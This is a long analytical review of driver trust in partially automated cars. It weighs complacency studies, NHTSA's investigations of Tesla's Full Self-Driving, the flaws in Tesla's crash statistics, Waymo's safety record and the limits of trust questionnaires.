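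According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that took part in the study, the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. The upward trend in glances away from the road is better evidence of complacency than this total, because a warning doesn't prove that the driver wasn't watching. Mueller and colleagues take some encouragement from the faster responses, which suggest that a car can train its driver, though the drivers may partly have been learning how much inattention the car allowed.

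A sister study had 29 people drive a Volvo for four weeks, in three groups with different versions of its Pilot Assist system. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than without it. Two of the groups were more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group didn't change, but IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they had the system on. People may have switched Pilot Assist on mainly on easy roads, where they would have felt free to eat anyway, which could explain part of the difference between driving with and without it, but not why two groups became more distracted over the month.

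### Drivers who did not step in

An experiment in Virginia suggests that drivers can become comfortable within hours. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, had 36 people spend about two hours on public roads in a car that seemed to switch between manual driving, partial automation (Level 2) and conditional automation (Level 3). An experimenter in the back seat was actually doing the automated driving. Afterwards, on a test track, the car was following another at about 45 mph in Level 3 mode when a cardboard box appeared in the lane. The car either braked to a stop or swerved round the box.

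Only two of the 34 people with usable video intervened. Eleven reached for the steering wheel. Twenty-two had been looking ahead just before the manoeuvre began, so most of those who did not intervene had not been looking elsewhere. Britten and colleagues conclude that most participants trusted the system enough not to intervene.

The drivers were right to let the car handle the box, so this result isn't evidence of overtrust. The researchers had told them that they didn't need to watch the road in Level 3 mode, and the car avoided the box without help. Participants also knew that the experimenter behind them had a second set of controls. The result shows that people will let a car handle a sudden hazard after a short, smooth introduction, but not that they would have done so if the car had been about to hit the box.

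Earlier tests of partial automation are closer to that case. Britten and colleagues cite two in which some drivers hit an object even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. These drivers could see the danger but did not act, perhaps because they expected the car to. This is a problem for any definition of supervision that only requires drivers to look ahead. Britten and colleagues want to know whether watching a car handle hazards well at Level 3 makes drivers slower to intervene when it is at Level 2.

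### Whether the supervisory role is at fault

Some researchers go further and blame the job itself more than how drivers do it. They start from the idea of meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out in 2018 with two conditions. The tracking condition requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, so a car should give road workers as much room as its driver would want to give them. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for what the system does be traceable to at least one person. Later work adds that people need the authority and ability to control the outcome.

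A supervising driver has the authority, because she can override the car whenever she likes, but her ability is more doubtful. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, describe such drivers as vulnerable because they carry legal and moral responsibility without the stable information, training and control needed to manage the risk. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (2025) applies the two conditions to the Tesla interviews and finds that tracking failed in bad weather and on poor roads, and that drivers' uneven compliance with safety rules made responsibility harder to trace.

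George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, used a simulator to compared two ways for a driver and automation to share the steering. In one mode, both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel, so the driver's role was closer to supervising. The 24 participants repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h. Once in every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

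Drivers reacted later and came closer to hitting the motorcyclist when the automation steered alone, even though George and colleagues had warned them that the car might fail and it failed in every trial. Part of the delay may be due to measurement, since the researchers detected drivers' responses differently in the two modes. Drivers who felt in control also tended to react more slowly, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They call their results preliminary, but if this pattern holds, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to their readiness.

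People don't seem to excuse a driver for being unable to intervene. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people one of five descriptions of a crash in which a car suddenly prompted its driver to take over and the driver failed to. In some versions the driver had been paying full attention, and in others had chosen to look at a screen or had drifted into thoughts about dinner or a holiday. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but still held the driver mainly responsible, rating the manufacturer about 56 points lower on a 100-point scale. A driver whose mind had wandered got about as much blame as one who had chosen to look at the screen.

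It seems fair to blame the driver who chose to read the news, since she made herself unable to respond. Blaming the driver whose mind wandered is harder to justify if people can't prevent that during a long, dull watch. Still, people can supervise a car in some conditions. Driving instructors supervise learners for a living, but learners make mistakes often enough to keep an instructor alert, as FSD Beta did with its users. The objection to making drivers supervise is therefore strongest for a system that hardly ever errs.

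On this view, a driver who switches the automation off may be rejecting the job of supervising it, whatever she thinks of the software. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the plant to manual control. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 26 professional safety drivers, who oversee test vehicles, in which early takeovers were a way of coping with faulty software. They also cite a warning that such workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators.

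### Which error costs more

Whether inattention is the larger error depends on how well the automation performs unsupervised. A driver who steers by hand when she should rely on the car can raise her crash risk by at most *p_h*, her own risk of crashing, because even perfect automation could only reduce that risk to zero. A driver who stops supervising can raise her crash risk by almost *p_a*, the automation's rate of dangerous errors.

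Suppose a driver steering by hand would crash once in a million motorway trips, and the automation errs 100 times in a million. If she supervises it well and catches 99.5% of its errors, 0.5 trips in a million end in a crash. If she is inattentive and catches 90%, ten do. Compared with good supervision, steering by hand therefore adds 0.5 crashes per million trips and inattention adds 9.5, nineteen times as many. But if the automation erred only once in ten million trips, reluctance would be the more harmful error, because steering by hand would add nearly one crash per million trips and inattention at most 0.1.

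IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and its president compares it to heated seats. If that is right, a driver who leaves it off gives up comfort but very little safety. Direct evidence on the harm caused by inattention is more limited. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, a study of press reports from 2015 to 2025, lists distraction as a factor in 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low-level automation and 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. The gap could partly reflect press coverage, since journalists may be more likely to mention distraction when a car has automation.

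### Too trusting on the motorway, too wary in town

All of this evidence of complacency is compatible with the view that drivers are averse to automation, because the same driver may trust the system too much on an empty motorway and too little in town. Averaging a driver's trust across both settings could hide both errors.

The Tesla interviews partly fit this view. Many users were relaxed with Autopilot but tense with FSD Beta, and their tension seems reasonable. One user counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip, about four per mile. These drivers may have trusted the automation too much on the motorway and about the right amount in town.

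The two errors are also connected, because complacency on easy roads can stop a driver from acting on sensible caution on hard ones. A driver who is wary of roadworks can take over before the cones only if she notices the sign. If she has become used to looking elsewhere over the previous forty minutes, her wariness won't help her until she is already in the roadworks.

If carmakers or safety campaigners raised trust in automation generally, a driver who is too wary in town and too trusting on the motorway would move closer to the right level in town but further from it on the motorway. Their message would also reach people who are already too comfortable with automation. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reports an IIHS survey of 600 regular users in which 53% of those with Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those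 with Nissan's ProPilot Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. A message that automated driving is safer than people think might persuade some reluctant drivers to switch it on at roadworks, but it would also reinforce the mistake of those who are comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

A campaign to get drivers to rely on automation at roadworks would need evidence that a supervised automated car is safer there than one driven manually, and that drivers keep supervising it after months of trouble-free use. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice at stepping in.

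## How automated systems perform in the conditions drivers fear

Whether a driver should rely on automation in fog or at a busy junction depends on how often it fails there and how often she would. People who disagree about whether her caution is rational or an aversion make different assumptions about whether automation does much worse in such conditions. For supervised cars, federal investigators have collected incidents and Tesla has published miles driven, but almost nobody has combined the two for a single kind of road. Better statistics are available for driverless taxis, but these differ from supervised cars in both their design and the job they do.

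### Fog, glare and dust

NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility since October 2024, starting with four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall or be closed without one. By then the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

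NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect. FSD relies on cameras alone to see the road. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it added software meant to recognise when the cameras could no longer see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's files recorded more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

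The system allegedly fails to detect both what is in front of the car and that conditions have impaired it. The second failure matters more for the driver's decision, because she can infer very little from the absence of a warning. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who takes over as soon as she sees fog doesn't have to wait for a warning that may come too late.

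Tesla has since changed the software. It began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla also said in 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare. In March, NHTSA didn't know which cars had the update, and it is also concerned about the updated version. In July it asked Tesla for test results and for the distances at which the cars can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and direct sun.

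The investigation covers reduced visibility, which NHTSA defines as something the car can't clear. Its letter gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with. The case against FSD in fog or low sun therefore doesn't extend to steady drizzle, although rain was one of the conditions in which people in the simulator studies were most reluctant to rely on automation.

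The nine crashes also don't establish a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla, and perhaps nobody inside, knows how many miles FSD has driven in fog, glare or dust. In early 2026 Tesla claimed a total of roughly eight billion FSD miles. If 1% of those were in such conditions, nine crashes would mean about one for every 9 million such miles. If 0.1% were, it would be about one for every 900,000. The nine may also be an undercount, since Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA is looking at six more incidents. Even a good estimate would need to be compared with the crash rate of people driving by hand in the same conditions.

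### Red lights and opposing lanes

The other investigation is closer to what drivers fear in cities. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis, of traffic violations committed with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The evaluation covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars.

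Most of the reports describe one of two errors. In the first, the car enters a junction against a red light. NHTSA found six reports of crashes that happened this way, four of them with injuries, and 18 complaints about how FSD handles red lights. In the second, the car moves into an oncoming lane, crosses a double yellow line, or tries to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. This error drew 18 complaints and two reports filed under the crash-reporting order. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

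Some of the cars stopped properly at the red light and then set off again while it was still red. This failure is hard to supervise because the driver has just watched the car do the right thing and has good reason to think the difficult part is over. A car that pulls away gently, at 2 metres per second squared, has moved four metres after two seconds and nine after three, which may put its front in the path of crossing traffic. NHTSA says it will focus on whether manoeuvres like these prevent the driver from supervising when FSD performs them unexpectedly. Some complainants said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

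Most of the incidents did not end in a crash, including 41 of the 44 that came from owners' complaints. In those cases, the driver may have braked in time or the road may have been empty. The low number of crashes is some evidence that supervision works at junctions, but owners who were frightened are more likely to complain than those who corrected the error easily, and those who never noticed the red light won't complain at all.

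NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 14 crash-order reports and 4 media reports as of December. Complaints alone had risen from 44 in October to 62, though news of an investigation also prompts people to complain. The Associated Press article *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) shows a much smaller increase because it compares the 62 complaints with October's figure of 58, which included other kinds of report. NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles driven with FSD on and off, and for its view of whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. Tesla's extended deadline was 23 February 2026.

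NHTSA has not published a rate from those answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the visibility investigation's page were either redacted or were requests from Tesla for redaction. The timeline of federal action in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs past mid-October 2026 and lists no finding or recall from either case.

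### What a report of "engaged" means

A federal order also requires carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may already have been steering by hand when a reported crash happened. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched one of these reports to a crash in New Jersey in July 2025, when a Model 3 failed to stop at a junction and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local news had treated the crash as ordinary human error. Tesla's report marked the automation as "Verified Engaged", meaning that Tesla had confirmed the engagement from the car's data.

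The news site Electrek has counted 4,669 such Tesla reports since 2019, 69 of them about fatal crashes, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*. The 264 in September 2026 were the most in any month. This doesn't necessarily mean the cars were getting worse, because Tesla's drivers were using FSD far more than before and some reports arrive late. The report on the Florida crash appeared more than three months after it happened.

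That crash happened on Interstate 75 just before four in the morning. A Model 3 hit the underside of a lorry that had overturned across two lanes, and also hit a man who had stopped to help. The man and two of the Tesla's passengers died. Three people also died in September in El Dorado Hills, California, when a Model Y left the road and hit a tree, according to Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA*. Later that month, a Model X hit a traffic-light pole in Naples, Florida, and a passenger died. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity in fatal Florida crash* notes that a system being engaged doesn't by itself establish that it caused a crash. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported on further filings.

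Readers can't learn much from the published crash reports about where the automation is weak. Tesla withholds the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the road met the conditions the system was designed for. So readers can't tell whether a crash involved Autopilot or FSD, which matters because Tesla users described the two as very different to supervise.

One crash happened in conditions similar to the roadworks that drivers worry about. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares closing a motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said that he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends stresses that investigators had not confirmed that it was on. If his account is true, the crash supports both the fear that the software can fail in such conditions and the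 fear that drivers will stop supervising it. NHTSA had already opened an investigation into similar crashes in 2021, covering 11 crashes by Teslas using Autopilot at emergency scenes. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023 to strengthen its checks on drivers, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

Several of these crashes happened where few drivers are wary. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes cars that reportedly stopped dead on motorways. A list of fatal crashes will always include many on fast roads, because crashes at high speed are more likely to kill and because people use the automation most there. But a driver who takes over only in town is still exposed to some of the system's failures.

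### Tesla's crash comparison, step by step

Tesla responds that cars with FSD engaged crash much less often than other cars. Its claims about the lives FSD could save assume that a car using FSD is at least seven times safer than the car it replaces. If that were true of supervised driving on every kind of road, most of drivers' caution would be mistaken. But the comparison reflects several differences besides the software.

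Tesla defines major collisions as those severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint. Reuters found that the American average Tesla compares them with included far milder crashes, as the Miami Herald reports. Tesla estimates that average by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes serious enough for a vehicle to need towing, which can happen without any airbag going off. This mismatch makes Tesla's vehicles look safer even if everyone drives equally well. Senator Markey's office (2026) raised the Reuters findings in a letter to NHTSA, arguing that such safety claims may shape how drivers use the system.

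Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and their owners probably differ from the average driver in age and income. Tesla's own figures give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that Teslas driven by hand, without active safety features such as automatic braking, had one major collision every 855,000 miles, compared with an American average of one every 660,000. These Teslas therefore went about 30% further between major collisions without any help from the software. Tesla also publishes a fairer comparison, between FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves with the safety features on, and it shows a smaller advantage for FSD.

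Differences in road mix are harder to correct for. Tesla estimates that American drivers have a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. A fleet that crashed at those rates would have one major collision about every 660,000 miles if 35% of its miles were on highways, and one about every 1,080,000 miles if 80% were. A fleet with more highway driving would therefore seem much safer even if its crash rate on each type of road were the same.

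Tesla reports highways separately from other roads, which deals with the crudest form of this problem. But it concedes that the federal databases have no comparable split, so it has to estimate the American baseline for each. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the estimate is too unreliable for the comparison. He notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that crashes are about three times as common off the highway in Tesla's baseline, while deaths are nearly twice as common on rural roads as on urban ones in NHTSA's figures. He multiplies the two ratios to get a discrepancy of 5.7, large enough to outweigh any claimed advantage. That seems too strong, since rural crashes can be deadlier without being more frequent, and rural roads aren't the same thing as highways. But his underlying worry is sound, because the comparison is unfair if "highway" miles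 with FSD are mostly on divided motorways and the baseline includes two-lane country routes.

Tesla's European figures, which EVwire sets out, show how much even a simple adjustment for road type can change.

| Roads | FSD (Supervised) | Manual Teslas with active safety | Claimed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 collisions in 65.5 million km | 137 in 578.1 million km | 5.1 times |
| Other roads | 9 in 36.6 million km | 490 in 717.6 million km | 2.7 times |
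| All roads | 12 in 102.1 million km | 627 in 1,295.7 million km | 4.1 times |

Manually driven cars had 4.1 times the collision rate of FSD cars, but 64% of the FSD kilometres were on highways, against 45% of the manual ones. If the FSD cars had kept their own collision rate on each type of road but driven the manual cars' mix, they would have had about 0.157 collisions per million km instead of 0.118, and the ratio would have fallen from 4.1 to 3.1. This adjustment only separates highways from "other roads", which include both quiet lanes and city junctions.

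The smaller advantage off the highway is what a cautious driver would expect, but the collision counts are too low to confirm it. On other roads, FSD cars had nine collisions, compared with about 25 expected at the manual rate. With so few collisions, the true advantage could be anywhere from a factor of about 1.5 to 6. On highways, where there were three collisions, the range is roughly 1.8 to 25. The two ranges overlap so much that the difference between highways and other roads may be due to chance.

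Both ranges stay above 1, a result sceptics should acknowledge. On these numbers, supervised FSD did better than manual driving in the same make of car with the same safety features, even off the highway, but the data can't show why.

### The human who rescues the system

The main reason is that a driver could step in throughout those kilometres. If the software made a dangerous error every 50,000 miles and drivers caught 99% of them, the fleet would crash once every 5 million miles and appear very safe. If drivers caught only 90%, the same fleet would crash once every 500,000 miles, a worse rate than Tesla's figure for the American average.

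This isn't a flaw for the break-even rule, because the driver needs to know how often errors get past a supervisor, and crashes of supervised cars measure that. But the results depend on who is supervising and where, and drivers choose when to leave FSD on. If wary drivers take over before fog, roadworks and awkward junctions, those miles count as manual driving and the FSD figures are left with the easier miles. Their caution then makes FSD's record look better, and people cite that record as evidence that the caution is unjustified. A driver who left FSD on in roadworks because of these statistics would be relying on a record that other drivers had built partly by switching it off there.

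Timing adds to the problem. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA asks about the last 15 seconds in its visibility investigation, and the federal reporting order covers the last 30. A five-second window will catch most crashes in which the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. But the Iowa simulator drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds to drive normally again after taking over. If a driver takes over in a hurry and crashes eight seconds later, still unsettled, Tesla would count it as a manual crash.

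In *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, Tesla claims a 99% reduction in minor collisions during highway lane changes, compared with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. As evidence that drivers were watching, it reports that only 2.5% of 513 million FSD lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. That is somewhat reassuring, but 2.5% is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and the absence of a warning is weak evidence of attention. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring doesn't work when the light is poor or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Highway lane changes also aren't what most drivers fear.

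### What insurers' researchers have found

Researchers outside the car industry have found less benefit. In 2024, IIHS and its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published comparisons of crashes and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW models sold with different sets of features. Automatic emergency braking was associated with fewer rear-end crashes, but adding partial automation brought no convincing further reduction.

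This method avoids one of the problems with Tesla's numbers. The researchers compared cars that had the feature with cars that didn't, over all of their driving, so drivers' choices about when to switch it on can't bias the comparison. But including all driving dilutes the effect. If partial automation halved crashes while it was on, but people used it for only 10% of their miles, total crashes would fall by 5%, which is easy to miss. So the studies make a large benefit unlikely for those cars as people actually used them, but they can't rule out a real benefit while the system is on. They also covered systems from the 2010s that mostly steered along well-marked roads, so the results don't show how current software handles a city junction.

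### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi's crash record is much easier to interpret because no driver can step in to prevent a crash. Kusano and colleagues (2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. All of them worked for Waymo, but they took its crashes from reports that federal rules require.

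Their results go against drivers' usual fears. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. None of the 11 types of crash they examined was significantly more common with Waymo.

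The benchmark comes from police records, adjusted for unreported injury crashes. If the adjustment is too large, it overstates Waymo's advantage, but it would have to be far too large to explain a gap of 96%. The benchmark averages all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so Waymo's lead over a sober, careful driver must be smaller, though these data don't show by how much. The miles were driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, none of which gets much snow.

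There are fewer outside checks. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's miles with those of human drivers, and found that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Waymo's advantage was almost as large against people driving recent cars with modern safety features, which helps answer the objection about vehicle age. Some of the study's co-authors were Waymo employees, so it adds a second source of data but isn't fully independent.

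An older study is still cited as evidence that automated cars perform badly at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding, writing in *Nature Communications* in 2024, matched about 2,100 crashes involving automated or partly automated cars with some 35,000 involving human drivers. Automated cars did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning. These figures are easy to misread because the study had no data on miles driven. If human drivers had 100 crashes per million miles by day and 10 at dusk, while automated cars had 10 by day and 5 at dusk, the ratio of dusk to daytime crashes would be five times as high for automated cars, even though they crashed half as often as human drivers at dusk. Comparisons based on miles, such as Waymo's, have superseded the study's result on turning for driverless cars at junctions. Kusano and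 colleagues sorted crashes by type, not by light, so their work doesn't answer the question about dusk.

Driverless cars do fail in unusual situations. In late 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The Austin school district had continued to record violations after an earlier fix. That December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets. In October 2026, NHTSA took up a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones, but had not yet decided whether to investigate. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

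These failures matter even though they have little effect on crash rates. A car that passes a stopped school bus will usually hit no one, but it could hit a child who steps out. The failures also match the Londoners' worry about unexpected situations better than they match a general fear of cities.

### Why a driverless record doesn't vouch for a supervised car

Waymo's record shows that a machine can handle city junctions better than the average person, but not that a Tesla can. Waymo's cars use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, and they drive in areas that the company has chosen and mapped in detail. A Tesla relies on cameras and can drive itself almost anywhere. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence that a driver who turns off her Tesla's automated driving at a junction is prejudiced.

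The role of the human differs too. Waymo had to make its software safe without a driver ready to take over. Her car's safety depends on both the software and her supervision. If she relaxed after reading Waymo's statistics, she would remove the supervision her car needs, which played no part in those statistics.

Tesla's robotaxi service appears to have a much worse crash record than the company's supervised FSD record would suggest. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by the robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, and compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, but that whole range is worse than the average driver's figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the robotaxi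 count may include bumps too slight to be counted in the other, and a safety monitor rode in the cars for most of that period.

### Which fears fit the evidence

For supervised cars, the fear of fog and low sun has the best support. The alleged mechanism is specific and affects the warning as well as the driving, and the regulator considers the concern serious enough for an engineering analysis. Wariness at traffic lights and in turns also has decent support, at least for FSD as it was in 2025, though Tesla's European figures give some reason to think an attentive driver can more than make up for the system's errors.

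There is hardly any evidence on how automated systems perform in ordinary rain. No one has published a crash rate for supervised cars at roadworks, and the Fairfield crash alone can't establish one. There is no published rate for supervised cars around pedestrians and cyclists either. Drivers may well be right to fear for them, but the only good data come from driverless taxis, and those are favourable. Some automated systems can therefore probably deal with cyclists at a junction, but a driver is right to say that she doesn't know whether hers can.

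Tesla's answers to NHTSA may not show how incident rates vary with driving conditions. The agency has asked for miles by month, by model and by whether FSD was on, which would finally let it convert its incident counts into rates. But it has not asked how many of those miles were in fog or work zones.

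## How trust is measured, and whether the measures can detect aversion

To judge whether a driver is averse, researchers need reliable failure rates for the automation in conditions such as fog or roadworks. They also need a measure of the driver that separates rejecting the automation more than its performance warrants from being cautious for good reason. Researchers designed most of the existing questionnaires, eye-tracking measures and takeover logs to measure how much people trust a system, not whether they trust it less than its performance warrants.

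### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it in 2000 under the same title as a 1998 US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Five statements are negative, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system", "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". Many researchers reverse the scores on the negative statements and average all 12.

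These statements are poorly suited to a driver who is supervising the car. At Level 2 she should be wary, because her job is to catch the car's errors. Saying so lowers her trust score, and the total doesn't show whether she is doing her job or rejecting the car. Familiarity also distorts the score. An owner who answers 7 to the statement about familiarity scores half a point higher overall than a newcomer who answers 1, even if they give the same answers to every other statement.

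Expert reviewers give the Trust in Automated Systems Survey 46% on a quality checklist in *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires. They object that the survey's creators never defined trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. The creators also tested single words but published full statements, without explaining how they derived them. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (2019), by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, reports that the survey's wording skews answers upwards. An average slightly above the midpoint could therefore hide some reluctance.

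In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 Americans each read a description of an AI system that performed either well or badly. Among those who read about a self-driving car, trust was 1.6 standard deviations higher when the car performed well, so the scale detects differences in performance. But the statement closest to the question of caution, "I am wary of the system", was the hardest to interpret because it fitted partly with the negative statements and partly with the positive ones.

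Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people, who each watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, with one behaving well and the other badly. In the staged video of the car behaving badly, the car approached a crossing and seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. A single trust score fitted people's answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one measure of fit still missed its target.

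Separate scores for trust and distrust could matter for a driver who trusts the car on open motorway but is suspicious of it near cones. If she averages 5.5 on the positive statements and 5.5 on the negative ones, her combined score is 4.25, almost the same as if she had answered 4 to everything. Yet Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on people and AI measure distrust. Walker and colleagues suggest that the two scores instead arise because people respond differently to negatively worded statements, whatever the topic. Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust and distrust were also associated with different emotions, and to different degrees.

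A newer questionnaire by Körber (2019) has 19 statements, divided into parts that cover several possible sources of trust. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists "The system works reliably", "The system state was always clear to me", "The developers are trustworthy" and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems". Comparing a driver's answers across the parts could help identify one who considers her car competent but dislikes automation in general. Researchers don't always keep the parts separate. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) used three of them and averaged them into one score because each had only a few statements.

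### Single questions during the drive

A questionnaire after a drive can't show whether trust fell at the traffic cones and recovered beyond them, so researchers often ask a single question several times during the drive. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, report that at Purdue they ask drivers "What is your current level of trust in the automation?" and "What is the current risk of an accident?"

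Drivers answer the single trust question while the car is waiting at a red light or a stop sign, when the risk of an accident is close to zero. They are presumably thinking of the road behind them or the road ahead, and different drivers may choose differently. With only one question, there are also no other answers to compare that might reveal a misunderstanding. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a compromise, a three-statement version of the older scale that is short enough to repeat.

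People may not be sure what they are rating, either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 British adults assess 15 predictions by software that looks for skin cancer in images. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. The three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. If drivers answer in the same way, a fall in "trust" in heavy rain may just be a lower estimate of how well the car will steer, and that estimate may be correct.

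### Takeovers, gaze and sweat

Logs of use and takeovers record reliance directly, without self-reports, but they can't show whether a driver took over out of distrust.

Gaze is the most popular alternative. Researchers measure how often and how long people look at the automation or at what it is doing, and treat more looking as less trust (Kohn et al., 2021, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*). The standard evidence comes from *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth et al., 2016), a simulator study that tracked the eyes of 35 people as they did a visually demanding task while the car drove itself. People who reported more trust checked on the automation less often, and checks became rarer as trust grew during the session. Hergeth and colleagues consider gaze a more direct measure of trust than other kinds of behaviour.

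A study of 35 people can show that a relationship exists without showing how strong it is. If such a study found a correlation of −0.4, for example, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.65.

Gaze is also most informative about trust when people are free to look away, as they were in that simulator. A supervising driver should watch the road however much she trusts the car, so her steady gaze may just mean that she is following the rules. Even when people don't have to look, gaze isn't always correlated with trust. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, people who trusted the vehicles more tended to look at approaching ones less while crossing in front of them, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.34 depending on how the vehicles drove. The correlations were practically zero while the same people were busy with a task away from the road.

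How much attention people give a side task can also be a clue to their trust. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, people with more trust in the automation paid more attention to a side task and less to the road. They also had lower electrodermal activity, which means their skin conducted electricity less well, as happens when people sweat less. But attention to a side task also depends on how interesting the task is, and people sweat for many reasons.

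Pupil size is just as ambiguous. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (2021), drivers with low trust had wider pupils early in the drive and scanned the road more often. They also reported a higher mental workload, which widens the pupils too. Distrust may have made the drive more tiring, as the researchers conclude, or drivers who found it tiring may have come to trust the car less.

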